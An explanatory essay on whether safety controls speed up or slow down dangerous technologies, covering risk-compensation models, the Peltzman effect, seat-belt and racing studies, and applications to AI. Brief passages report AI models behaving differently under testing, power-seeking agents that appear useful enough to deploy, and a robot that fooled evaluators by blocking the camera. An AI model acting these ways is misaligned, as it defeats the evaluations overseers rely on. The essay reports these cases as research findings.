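# Does Making a Dangerous Technology Controllable Speed Up or Slow Down Its Development and Use?

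## What does it mean to control a dangerous technology?

Many useful technologies can also do great harm, including cars, dams, nuclear reactors, laboratory viruses and, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People respond partly by building control mechanisms, which are devices, procedures or rules that help those responsible for a technology make it do what they intend. Examples include car brakes, locks on warheads and reactor inspections. Economists, arms controllers and AI researchers disagree about whether such mechanisms speed up or slow down a technology's development and use. A mechanism that makes a technology safer gives people less reason to hold back from it, but may also give cautious people a way to do so.

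In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter remarked that "motorcars are traveling faster than they otherwise would because they are provided with brakes". He was writing about business. Patents, trade secrets and long contracts look like restrictions on competition, but he argued that firms need such protection before they will invest in a product whose market may soon vanish. The remark holds for cars too. Brakes make each kilometre safer, but they also make higher speeds worth choosing, since few people would drive at 100 kilometres an hour in a car that could not stop. Schumpeter did not ask whether this leads to more road deaths or fewer. Nor did he dwell on the fact that drivers use brakes to slow down, for example on a steep hill, where a car without brakes would speed up.

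### Five kinds of control

Controllability is how far people can make a technology do what they intend, limit its effects, decide who uses it, and stop or undo it. People who argue about control often mean different parts of this.

Reliable behaviour is the most familiar part of control. A lift behaves reliably if it goes to the floor whose button you pressed, whether it carries one passenger or eight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, similarly defines a reliable AI system as one that consistently performs its intended function under the conditions for which its makers designed it. Alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend, falls mostly under reliable behaviour.

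Containment means assuming that something will go wrong and limiting how far the damage spreads. A fireguard keeps a log fire's sparks off the carpet without changing how the fire burns. A high-security laboratory contains a virus in a similar way. AI developers do it by "sandboxing" a system, for instance by cutting off its internet access.

Controlling a technology can mean restricting who uses it or making it do what its user wants. A car key does the first, while steering and brakes do the second and work equally well for a thief. *The Alignment Trap*, a forum post about AI safety, asks "controllable by whom" if researchers succeed in making AI systems controllable, since any sufficiently powerful government or company could use the same tools. Nuclear weapons have an equivalent of the car key called a permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without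 authorization.

Control can also mean the ability to stop a technology or reverse its effects. An operator may be able to stop a technology without being able to reverse what it has done. For example, an operator can shut down a chemical plant in minutes and still have no way to recover gas that has escaped. Stopping can also be only partly possible, as when a company can switch off an AI model on its own servers but not the copies that other people have downloaded. Loss of control, in its full sense, means that a technology causes serious effects that its operators did not intend and can neither stop nor reverse.

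Verification means checking how other people use their machines. A lorry's tachograph records how long the driver has been at the wheel, so an inspector can check whether a haulage firm is keeping to the legal limit, and an honest firm has less reason to fear that its competitors are cheating. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly checks that civil nuclear material has not gone into weapons. For AI, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes building the checks into the computing hardware. If a rule required a model to pass a test for deceptive behaviour, for example, the hardware would let its developer prove to outsiders that it had passed. The paper describes even notions of safety focused on loss of control as still somewhat nebulous, so for now such a rule would lack a good test.

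Most of these mechanisms do not change what the technology can do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that access restrictions, limits on what an AI system may execute, effective review and containment may all reduce risk while the system keeps its useful abilities. A product that is safer and just as capable is more attractive, so these controls can affect how quickly the technology is developed and used.

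### Development, adoption and spread

"Speeding up" a technology is also ambiguous. It can refer to development (building more capable versions), adoption (using existing versions more widely or intensively), or spread (new actors acquiring the technology). One mechanism may increase one of these while reducing another. For example, strict prescription rules for a strong painkiller might increase adoption by making doctors more willing to prescribe it, but reduce spread by keeping it away from street dealers.

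*AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, divides the process into more stages: the invention of new AI methods, innovation in products that use them, adoption by a person or firm, and diffusion, the broader social process through which adoption rises. The essay finds that safety concerns act as a speed limit in high-stakes uses. Self-driving cars improved through a loop in which better technology allowed driving in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the technology. A game-playing program completed a comparable loop in hours, but the cars took over two decades because developers could not safely make each round much larger than the last. If this explanation is right, an easy way to make test drives safe would have sped up development as well as adoption.

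Narayanan and Kapoor think that the risks of AI, like its benefits, come mainly from deployment. Others think some of the danger comes earlier, during training. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a mathematical model of AI progress, separates "state hazard", the danger of having an AI system of a given capability in use, from "step hazard", the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. State hazard accumulates each month, and step hazard accumulates with each gain in capability. In this model, a pause in development therefore adds state hazard, because existing systems remain dangerous while it lasts. The pause still lowers the total hazard if safety research done in the meantime reduces later hazards by more than the pause adds.

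### Harm per use and total harm

Why does danger hold anyone back in the first place? The simplest answer is a decision rule: use the technology if its benefit exceeds the probability of an accident times the loss the accident would cause. In symbols, go ahead if

B > p × L

where B is the benefit, p the probability and L the loss. *Legal Theory*, a Harvard teaching text on law and economics, gives the example of a fire that would do $10,000 of damage to a neighbour's house and has an expected cost of only $100, which implies a probability of 1%. Spending $9,999 to prevent that fire would be a waste, although it looks like a bargain to anyone who considers only the fire that happened.

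The legal scholar Steven Shavell applied the rule to driving. His *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) judges legal rules by the benefits people get from their activities minus the total losses from accidents. According to the paper, a driver who must pay for every pedestrian he injures will drive with due care, and only when the trip is worth more to him than the payments he expects to make. As *Sharing Residual Liability* also points out, people can reduce accidents either by taking more care, for instance by driving slower, or by cutting back on the risky activity. Like extra care, a control mechanism lowers p, which weakens the reason for cutting back.

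The expected number of accidents is the probability per user times the number of users:

expected accidents = p × N

Suppose ten people use a technology and each has a 2% chance of an accident. The expected number of accidents is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. If engineers then cut the risk to 0.5% and the number of users grows to a hundred, the expected number rises to 100 × 0.005 = 0.5, even though each user is four times safer. With forty users it would have stayed at 0.2, and with fewer it would have fallen. For small changes, expected accidents rise when a 1% fall in the probability of an accident increases use by more than about 1%.

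Under the decision rule, a lower accident risk could attract the ninety new users. Suppose an accident costs its victim $1 million. When the risk is 2%, the expected loss is $20,000, and only the ten people who value the technology at more than that will use it. When the risk is 0.5%, the expected loss is $5,000, and everyone who values the technology at between $5,000 and $20,000 will use it too. Nobody has to be careless for this to happen. Existing users may also take bigger risks, which economists call risk compensation, and that would raise the total further.

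If all hundred users bear their own losses and understand the odds, each of them is better off than before, even though there are more accidents. The outcome can be worse when users ignore externalities, which are harms to other people. Someone who pays for only a tenth of the damage counts an expected loss of $500 instead of $5,000, so he will go ahead for a gain of $600 and leave others with an expected loss of $4,500.

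If a single accident by any user would end everything, the relevant risk is the chance of at least one accident. That chance is about 18% for ten users who each have a 2% chance of an accident, and about 39% for a hundred users at 0.5% each. Risk also accumulates over time. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a hazard rate of 1% a month (the chance of catastrophe in a month given that none has happened yet) comes to about 11% over a year. Halving the hazard rate but facing it for more than twice as long increases the total chance of catastrophe.

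Environmental economists call this pattern the rebound effect. *Expert Assessment* (2025) defines it as an efficiency gain leading to more demand and consumption, which adds to environmental damage. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and the environment, cites estimates that self-driving cars would increase the distance households travel by 2% to 47%. These estimates cover travel rather than crashes, but they show how much the outcome depends on how users respond. To keep total crashes level, crashes per kilometre would have to fall by about 2% at the low end of that range and about 32% at the high end.

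The total also depends on which uses are counted. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that rules aimed at particular uses of AI tend to move harm into unregulated areas, where fewer people are looking. Accidents among licensed users could then fall while total harm rose.

### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that control encourages development and use by removing a reason for restraint, so people build more, use more, or let more actors take part. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) observes that when a technology is hard to make safe, people might adjust their use to the degree of safety achieved. Bengio and colleagues likewise write that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and impede adoption. If so, fixing those problems would help adoption, which is what many advocates of AI safety want.

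Some safety researchers have applied the hypothesis to their own work. *Representation Engineering* (2023) presents a method for reading and steering what goes on inside an AI model. Its appendix on side effects acknowledges that people may worry less about AI systems that only pretend to share human goals, and that developers or countries may then race harder, but the paper does not measure this. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns more generally that safety work can sometimes hasten the onset of AI risks, partly because some of it also makes systems more capable. Speeding up development by making systems more capable is different from speeding it up by making them easier to control, so evidence for one effect should not count as evidence for the other.

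The rival hypothesis is that control restrains development and use, because it makes waiting, inspection and agreement possible. A government that cannot see what its rival is building has a reason to build first. If inspectors can look, it can wait with less risk and sign a limit it would otherwise have thought naive. Owners who can switch a technology off can also change their minds about using it. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes that the Baruch Plan, an early attempt to put nuclear technology under international control through the United Nations, failed, but that states later established regimes against testing and proliferation. Cold War protocols and shared safety technologies made accidental or unauthorized use less likely. The sequence fits the hypothesis, though it does not show that better control produced the agreements.

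Each hypothesis holds only for certain people. Control can encourage only those whom fear is holding back, so it won't speed up a developer who is already moving as fast as possible. It can restrain only those who want to slow down but lack the means. Both kinds of people may exist at once, and in a race, what one developer does with a safety gain also depends on what the others do with theirs. The two hypotheses can therefore both be right, either about different people or because one holds for adoption and the other for spread.

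### Perceived and actual control

Users apply the decision rule to the risk they believe the technology carries, but the number of accidents depends on the real risk. The earlier example shows how much the difference can matter, if ten people use the technology when they believe the risk is 2% and a hundred use it when they believe the risk is 0.5%.

| Expected accidents | Real risk 2% | Real risk 0.5% |
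|---|---|---|
| Users believe 2% (10 users) | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Users believe 0.5% (100 users) | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Accidents increase tenfold when people trust a control mechanism that does nothing, and fall by three quarters when the mechanism works without anyone noticing.

People can easily come to trust controls that have no effect. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* argues that audits and certificates can also mislead, because they let regulators infer control from the process without seeing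 any effect, and that the organisations best at compliance may simply be better at managing appearances. AI systems may also behave differently when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith argues that an AI agent that visibly misbehaves is of little use, and that commercial caution will probably keep most such agents off the market. He worries more about an agent that would seek power in unintended ways but does what people want often enough to seem worth deploying.

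## When does a safer technology lead its user to take more risk?

When a technology becomes safer, its user may take so much more risk that a disaster becomes more likely than before. This can happen even if he understands the danger perfectly and would suffer the disaster himself. Sam Peltzman claimed in 1975 that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. In *Notes on Risk Compensation* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the economist Philip Trammell used a simple model with one decision-maker and no rivals to show when the offset should be partial, complete or more than complete.

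### A model with one developer

Trammell's running example is a company developing an AI system that might cause a catastrophe, though he points out that the same mathematics fits anyone using anything that might go wrong. People outside the company first do an amount of safety work, S. The company then chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is and how widely it deploys it. The probability of avoiding the catastrophe, which Trammell calls survival, is

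survival = e^(−C/S)

where e is about 2.718. Survival is certain when C is zero and falls as C rises. Safety work slows the fall, so if S doubles, the company can double C and face exactly the same danger as before.

If the catastrophe happens, the company gets nothing. Otherwise it gets C + k. Trammell measures capability by its benefit to the company, so one more unit of C is worth one more unit of benefit. The other term, k, is how much better life without the technology is than the catastrophe. The company therefore picks the C that maximizes

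expected benefit = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

Suppose it considers raising C a little. Each extra unit increases the prize by a proportion 1/(C + k) and reduces the chance of collecting it by a proportion 1/S. Going further pays as long as the gain is larger than the loss, which means as long as C + k is less than S. The company stops at

C = S − k

or stays at zero if S is less than k. Putting this choice into the survival formula gives

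survival = e^(k/S − 1)

once S exceeds k.

If k is zero, safety work doesn't improve the chance of survival. This is the case for a firm that will go bankrupt if its new product fails or if it never launches one. The firm sets C equal to S, so its chance of survival stays at about 37%.

If k is positive, safety work lowers the chance of survival. Trammell considers this the more typical case, since most people would rather live without a technology than die from it. When k = 1 and S = 1, for example, the company leaves the technology alone, and survival is certain. When S rises to 2, the company chooses C = 1 and the chance of survival falls to 61%. When S rises to 4, it chooses C = 3 and the chance falls to 47%. The company's choices are rational, because its expected benefit rises from 1 to 1.2 and then to 1.9.

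This happens because k matters less as S grows. At S = 2, half of what the company stands to lose is what it could have had without the technology. At S = 4, that share is only a quarter, because the technology provides most of the benefit. As S keeps growing, the company comes to act almost like the firm with nothing to fall back on, and its chance of survival falls towards 37%.

Safety work improves the user's chance of survival only if k is negative, which means the user would rather suffer the catastrophe than go without the technology. He is like a prisoner on an island who would rather drown than stay, and so will try to swim away in almost any weather. When k = −1, raising S from 1 to 4 raises the chance of survival from 14% to 29%. Such a user takes huge risks from the start, so his risk-taking grows proportionally less than the safety work does.

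These results don't depend on one exact formula. A reader of the post objected that some uses of AI pose no threat, so survival should stay near certain at first as capability grows. Trammell answered with a formula that has this property, survival = 1 − C²/S, and found that a company with k = 0 still offsets every safety gain, keeping survival at two thirds. The results depend on safety work letting the company multiply its capability by the same factor, wherever it started, without extra danger.

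### Safety work as a price cut

Trammell compares the company to a shopper who spends a fixed budget on carrots, which stand for capability, and potatoes, which stand for survival. A government that wants people to eat more carrots funds better carrot farming, which makes carrots cheaper. The shopper will probably buy at least as many carrots as before, but she may buy more or fewer potatoes. If she finds the two vegetables much the same, she will replace potatoes with carrots. If she likes a certain ratio of carrot to potato in her stew, she will spend some of the savings on potatoes. If she always spends the same share of her budget on each, she will buy as many potatoes as before.

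In the model, safety work lets the company have more capability at the same risk, which encourages it to increase capability. When k = 0, survival has no value without the technology, and the company increases capability just enough to leave its risk unchanged. When k is positive, survival is worth having even without the technology. Capability and survival are then partial substitutes, so the company increases capability further and accepts a lower chance of survival.

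Some safety work instead increases how much safety users gain by holding back. An airbag that works only below 50 kilometres an hour makes slow driving safer but not fast driving, so it gives drivers a reason to slow down. Trammell therefore recommends, other things being equal, work that protects the medium-capability system a company was going to release anyway, without doing as much for the stronger system it was holding back out of fear. This strategy has a limit. Survival is already certain at C = 0, so any safety work must help more at some higher level of capability than it does there.

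### When the benefits run out

So far, the company could always gain by increasing capability. With real technologies, the gains end at some point, because more capability costs too much or customers have no use for it. Suppose that k is still 1, but C cannot go above 3.

| Safety work S | C without a cap | Survival without a cap | C with a cap of 3 | Survival with a cap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
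| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

With the cap, survival falls until S reaches 4, which is the cap plus k, and then rises because the company can no longer offset safety gains by taking more risk. Survival returns to the 61% it had at S = 2 only when S reaches 6, and it never quite returns to 100%.

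Trammell uses aeroplanes as a historical illustration. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once they were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly reduced the chance of a crash per flight. Flying recklessly would save passengers only a few minutes and a little money, so pilots had hardly anything to gain by offsetting the improvement with more risk. The illustration is looser than the model because it measures the early rise in danger by total crashes and the later fall by crashes per flight.

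Compensation should be strongest where danger deters people from much of what they would otherwise do. Trammell thinks that if heroin, for example, became exactly as safe as alcohol, more people would eventually use it than now drink alcohol, and it would kill more people than alcohol does. He similarly explains the large compensation researchers have reported in motor racing, where driving slightly faster can decide who wins.

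A lower cap on capability makes the dip in survival shallower. If a law limited C to 1 in the example, survival would never fall below 61%, and at S = 4 it would be 78% instead of 47%. Trammell mentions a policy that raises safety and caps capability together, but he admits that a hard cap is artificial. Benefits usually tail off gradually, so if planes became 1% safer, people would still fly a little more or take a little less care, though the change would be much smaller than 1%.

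### Is anyone holding back?

It is hard to say where AI now is on the U-shape. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast to develop AI, points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. Another approach is to look at whether fear is restraining developers.

A commenter on Trammell's post objected that compensation requires "meaningful restraint", with people achieving much less than they might if safety were no worry. The commenter did not see this happening in AI and thought it might never happen, in which case the world would continue at nearly full speed until success or disaster. Safety work would then be straightforwardly good. In the capped example, a company at S = 10 is already at the maximum, and raising S to 30 simply lifts survival from 74% to 90%.

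The commenter also considered a future in which developers do hold back. The danger then is that one developer thinks the risk is much lower than the others do and goes ahead. A lot of technical safety work helps people reach a shared understanding of the risks, which makes this less likely. Such work could therefore be valuable even where risk compensation is strongest.

Trammell largely accepted the point about the present. He edited his introduction to say that it was not obvious to him whether compensation is a big deal for AI, and guessed that developers were not holding back much at the time, though he thought this could well change. Early systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous, so their developers gave up little because of safety concerns. With a system that would bring utopia if it worked but carried a large risk of catastrophe, a frightened developer would be giving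 up an enormous benefit, and each safety gain would tempt the developer to pursue more of it. Trammell was glad to hear that much safety research might mainly inform people about risk, and said that worries about compensation were a reason to keep it that way.

I see no conflict between these positions, because the objection is about how developers behave now and the reply is about how they may behave later, when they have more to lose.

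### Who bears the loss and who does the work

People often confuse risk compensation with moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening*, a paper about detecting illness from people's internet searches, treats the two terms as synonyms. A cyclist who rides faster because he has better brakes is compensating for a lower risk. Leaving his bicycle unlocked because it is insured is moral hazard, since he raises the risk of theft even though nothing has become safer.

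Adding insurance to Trammell's model makes the difference visible. Suppose the bad outcome is an ordinary business accident, and the insurer pays the company an amount b if it happens. The company's best choice becomes

C = S − (k − b)

so insurance works exactly like a reduction in k. With k = 1 and S = 2, an uninsured company chooses C = 1 and avoids the accident 61% of the time. If it has insurance worth b = 1, it chooses C = 2 and avoids the accident only 37% of the time, with no change in safety work. Cancelling the policy would remove the moral hazard. It would not remove risk compensation, since the uninsured company also takes more risk when S rises.

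*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley" in the alignment of AI systems. Even a selfish developer would not release a very unsafe system, because they would be hurt too, and a very safe system does little harm. In between, a system may be safe enough for the developer to profit from releasing it but too dangerous for society, because the developer ignores some of the harm to others.

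The valley differs from the dip in the U-shape, where survival falls while the company becomes better off. Suppose a bystander would share the catastrophe but gets only a fifth of the company's benefit from each unit of capability. Without the technology, his life is worth 1. With C capped at 3, his expected benefit is 0.73 when S is 2, 0.76 when S is 4, and 1.19 when S is 10. The technology leaves him worse off until S reaches about 6.4, whereas the company gains once S passes 1.

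Safety work by outsiders can also fail because the company responds by doing less of its own, which economists call crowding out. Suppose the company would have done 4 units of safety work itself, but does only 2 after outsiders contribute 2. Then S remains 4, C remains 3, and survival remains 47%. The company takes no extra risk, but the outsiders have only saved it money. Trammell leaves this effect out of his main model to show that compensation can be extreme without it.

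Guest and colleagues think crowding out is most likely when alignment work mainly makes AI systems more useful, because companies already have good commercial reasons to do that work. They advise governments and charities to favour work that reduces large-scale risks a lot relative to how much it improves the product.

### Delay and misjudgement

Compensation takes time. Drivers first have to notice that cars have become safer, perhaps because fewer of their friends get hurt, and then change their habits. Governments may take longer still to raise speed limits. In the example with k = 1, suppose S rises from 2 to 4 while the company is still at C = 1. Survival rises from 61% to 78%, then falls to 47% once the company has moved to C = 3. Anyone who measured the effect before that move would correctly conclude that the safety work had raised survival up to that point.

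Trammell uses the delay to explain why many studies find little or no compensation. He also cites an old thought experiment in which drivers would surely take more care if the steering wheel had a metal spike pointing at their chests. This shows that people respond to danger, but not that they respond to a new seat belt by enough to matter. He expects compensation to be only partial in most cases, because of the delay and because most users are not far below the level they would choose if safety were no concern.

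The model also assumes that the company knows how safe its technology is. A company that always believes twice as much safety work has been done as really has will take too much risk, but more safety work still backfires if k is positive, just as it does for a company with accurate beliefs. Errors about how much a new measure adds matter more. When k = 0, an accurate company offsets every gain exactly, so survival stays at 37% as S rises from 1 to 4. If the company instead thinks its technology has become sixteen times safer, it sets C = 16 and survival falls to 2%. If it thinks the technology has become only twice as safe, it sets C = 2 and survival rises to 61%.

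Guest and colleagues give an example of how developers can overrate a safety gain. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead put its gripper between the object and the camera, and the people judging it thought it had succeeded. They also warn that a method may work on today's AI systems but not on more capable ones, so its success now may make people too relaxed about later systems.

Real people may not weigh risks the way the company in Trammell's model does. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) had participants wear either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap, fitted with what they were told was an eye tracker. The helmet group scored higher on laboratory measures of risk-taking, although the tasks involved no danger that a helmet could reduce. Trammell's model predicts no change here, because the helmet made nothing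 safer. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet unconsciously reminded participants of safety. If so, a control mechanism could encourage risks that it does nothing to prevent, though laboratory scores may not predict behaviour on a road.

A different psychological theory holds that people have a preferred level of perceived risk and adjust their behaviour to return to it. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study from the COVID-19 pandemic, calls this risk homeostasis and distinguishes it from risk compensation, which refers only to the observed behaviour. In Trammell's model, a company with k = 0 also keeps its risk constant, but it does so because it weighs benefit against danger, not because it has a target level of risk. People in the face mask study came closer to a partner who wore a mask, but this offset at most part of the mask's protection.

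*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarizes a review by Hedlund (2000), which found that safety measures led people to take more risk in some settings but not in others. The response depended on whether people could see the measure, what effect they thought it had, whether they had a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they had over the situation. A driver can feel better brakes and decide to go faster, but he may never learn that his car's frame has been strengthened. A passenger who does learn about the frame still can't control the car's speed.

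## What happened when cars, trains and rivers were made safer?

In the mid to late 1960s the US government made carmakers fit seat belts for every occupant, energy-absorbing steering columns, tougher windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. The brakes help prevent crashes, while the other devices only make a crash less likely to kill the people in the car. Deaths should therefore have fallen, unless drivers responded by crashing more often.

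### Peltzman's estimate

Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) estimated how many people would have died without the rules, based on how death rates had moved with incomes and other conditions, and compared the result with actual deaths. Engineering studies implied that without the devices there would have been 120 deaths for every 100 that occurred. Peltzman put the number at about 100, so by his estimate the rules had saved no lives on balance. He called the offset "virtually complete".

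He also found that the safety measures that saved some car occupants had led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents. One would expect this if protected drivers were taking more risks, since a padded dashboard does not protect pedestrians. In a longer study for the American Enterprise Institute later that year, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), Peltzman more cautiously called the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

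The weak point in Peltzman's analysis is his estimate of how many people would have died without regulation. If that estimate is too low by a sixth, a successful policy looks useless. Leon Robertson, an injury researcher, argued in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) that Peltzman had combined deaths that should have been analyzed separately and had used poor substitutes for what he wanted to measure. For example, motorcyclist deaths depend partly on how many motorcycles are on the road and whether riders wear helmets. When Robertson accounted for motorcycles and removed the doubtful measures, he found with the same model that regulation had reduced deaths and that pedestrian deaths had not changed. The economist Christopher Garbacz re-estimated the model with richer data in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*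 (1985) and found little or no offsetting behavior.

In *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (1981), Robertson compared regulated and unregulated vehicles using records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978, adjusting for vehicle type and age. He estimated that the federal standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths in those four years. Regulated cars were also in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more.

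Peltzman's critics also face the difficulty of estimating what would have happened without the rules. Robertson later credited government safety policies with saving 5.8 million lives between 1968 and 2015. ISHN's *Researcher says auto safety measures prevented millions of deaths* notes that this was almost ten times an earlier government estimate and that another safety expert considered it far too high.

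Peltzman has since called his study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. But he stands by the theory. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he points out that his critics agree drivers respond to safety devices but disagree with him about how much.

### Seat belt laws

Seat belt laws offer a better test because US states passed them at different times. New York was first, in December 1984, and every other state except New Hampshire had followed by 1997. Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003) tracked belt use and road deaths in the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. It counted deaths among car occupants separately from deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, because more people outside cars should die if belts make drivers careless.

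States with higher belt use had more deaths both inside and outside cars, and some earlier researchers had taken this as proof of compensation. But people are more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous, so danger could be causing belt use rather than the reverse. Cohen and Einav controlled for lasting differences between states and nationwide changes from year to year, then looked only at the changes in belt use that the laws had produced. This works if a state's politics, rather than its death toll, determined when it passed a law, and they found no sign that rising deaths had prompted the laws.

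The apparent harm then disappeared. A 10% increase in belt use reduced deaths among car occupants by about 1.3% and had no statistically significant effect on anyone else.

A result can be insignificant because there is no effect or because the data are too noisy to show one. Here, the central estimate is that 10% more belt use lowers deaths outside cars by 0.4%, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 2.8% to a rise of about 2%. At the time, about 35,000 car occupants and 5,000 other people died on US roads each year. In the worst case within that margin, 10% more belt use would lead to about 100 more deaths outside cars and about 470 fewer inside them. Riskier driving could therefore have offset a fifth of the lives saved without the study detecting it, but it almost certainly did not offset all of them.

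In one version of the analysis, however, laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with about 8% more deaths outside cars. The effect vanished in another version, and Cohen and Einav could not explain it. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the work with another 22 years of data, and the effect was no longer statistically significant. But when they gave more weight to populous states, deaths outside cars rose in three of four analyses after states switched to this stricter enforcement. The stricter laws reduced deaths among car occupants by 5% to 9%, and this result held under every method they tried.

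Seat belts still saved fewer lives than the government had expected. It predicted that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 5,536 lives a year, while Cohen and Einav estimated 1,500 to 3,000. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) describes a similar gap across the literature. Crash tests and police accident records suggest that belts cut deaths by 40% to 60%, but studies of whole states suggest closer to 10%.

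These percentages exaggerate the gap because they measure different things. The first is how much a belt reduces its wearer's risk, and the second is how much a state's deaths fall when belt use doubles, assuming the effect stays proportional. If a belt cuts its wearer's risk of death by 45% and nothing else changes, raising belt use from 68% to 90% would reduce occupant deaths by about 14%. Cohen and Einav estimate that the same increase would reduce all road deaths by 4% to 8%, roughly a third to a half as much.

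Compensation may explain part of the shortfall, but careful drivers may explain some of it too. They are more likely to wear belts and less likely to have severe crashes, so accident records make belts look more effective than they are. Police files also leave out everyone who did not crash. If belts made people drive faster and crash more often, the files would include the extra crashes but not show that belts had caused them. Maheshri and Winston therefore consider statewide data more trustworthy. They also cite their earlier work with Fred Mannering, in which riskier driving appeared to cancel the benefit of early airbags and antilock brakes.

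### Motor racing

Compensation is easier to study in stock-car racing than on ordinary roads, where weather, traffic and drivers vary so much. In NASCAR, the main American stock-car series, organisers dictate the safety equipment, the cars are similar, and the same drivers return to the same tracks. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, used NASCAR race and accident records to test whether drivers took more risks as their cars became safer. The study covers 1972 to 1993, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015).

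Safer cars led to more crashes. Total injuries still fell, according to Jayski's *Study* (2007), because the extra crashes offset only part of the equipment's benefit, even among professional racers.

Later work on NASCAR found the same kind of response. Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014) quotes results from Andrew Maness's study of 662 races from 1994 to 2013. Maness found that a 10% improvement in driver safety increased recklessness by up to 3.8%. A neck restraint, softer track walls and a redesigned car together led to 3.6% more wrecked vehicles. Driver deaths would still fall if these changes made each wreck as little as 3.5% less deadly.

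Safer cars can put bystanders at more risk, even though drivers may benefit overall. In *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, Pope and Tollison (2010) compared races before and after a major NASCAR safety rule. They found more accidents on the track and more danger to spectators and pit crews after the rule.

The strongest result comes from Formula One. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Drivers responded most to changes that made an accident less likely to be fatal.

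In *Notes on Risk Compensation*, Trammell attributes the stronger response in racing to the larger rewards for speed. Driving 2% faster saves a commuter about half a minute on a 30-minute trip, but over the same half-hour it puts a racing driver more than half a minute ahead, which may be the difference between first place and tenth. Racing drivers also know exactly what equipment they have, so some of the difference between racing and road studies may come from the response being easier to measure in racing.

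### Trains and mines

Drivers can respond to safety improvements only by changing how or how much they drive. A railway company can also run heavier trains, and a mine owner can reopen an abandoned seam.

Before air brakes, crews stopped American freight trains by running along the wagon roofs and turning a brake wheel on each wagon. George Westinghouse patented an air brake in 1869 that let the engine driver brake the whole train at once. His later automatic version kept air pressure in a pipe along the train, and a drop in pressure applied the brakes, so a train that broke in two would stop by itself. Air brakes made longer, heavier and faster trains practical. An 1893 federal law required interstate railways to use air brakes and automatic couplers, and gave them several years to comply.

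In the year to June 1893, American railways killed about 2,700 of their 870,000 workers, according to the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. In the year to June 1907, they killed about 4,500 of 1.67 million. Annual deaths rose by two thirds, but the death rate fell from about 3.1 to 2.7 per thousand workers.

The extra deaths should not be blamed on the brakes. These figures include every kind of fatal accident at work, and the economy was growing, with more freight to move and stronger rails and engines. Air brakes made heavy trains possible, but the railways would have expanded without them, perhaps with even more deaths. Nobody can tell from these figures how much of the growth came from the brakes.

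The miners' safety lamp fits Peltzman's theory more closely. Coal seams give off firedamp, a mostly methane gas that a candle can ignite. In 1815 the chemist Humphry Davy enclosed a lamp's flame in fine wire gauze. Gas could burn inside the gauze, but the wire drew off so much heat that the flame did not usually spread outside. Mine owners could now work gassy seams that had been too dangerous, and return for the pillars of coal that earlier miners had left to hold up the roof.

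According to a frequently quoted count given to a parliamentary committee in 1835, explosions in the coalfields of Durham and Northumberland killed 447 people in the eighteen years before the safety lamp came into use and 538 in the eighteen years after. If the figures are right, deaths rose by a fifth despite the lamp.

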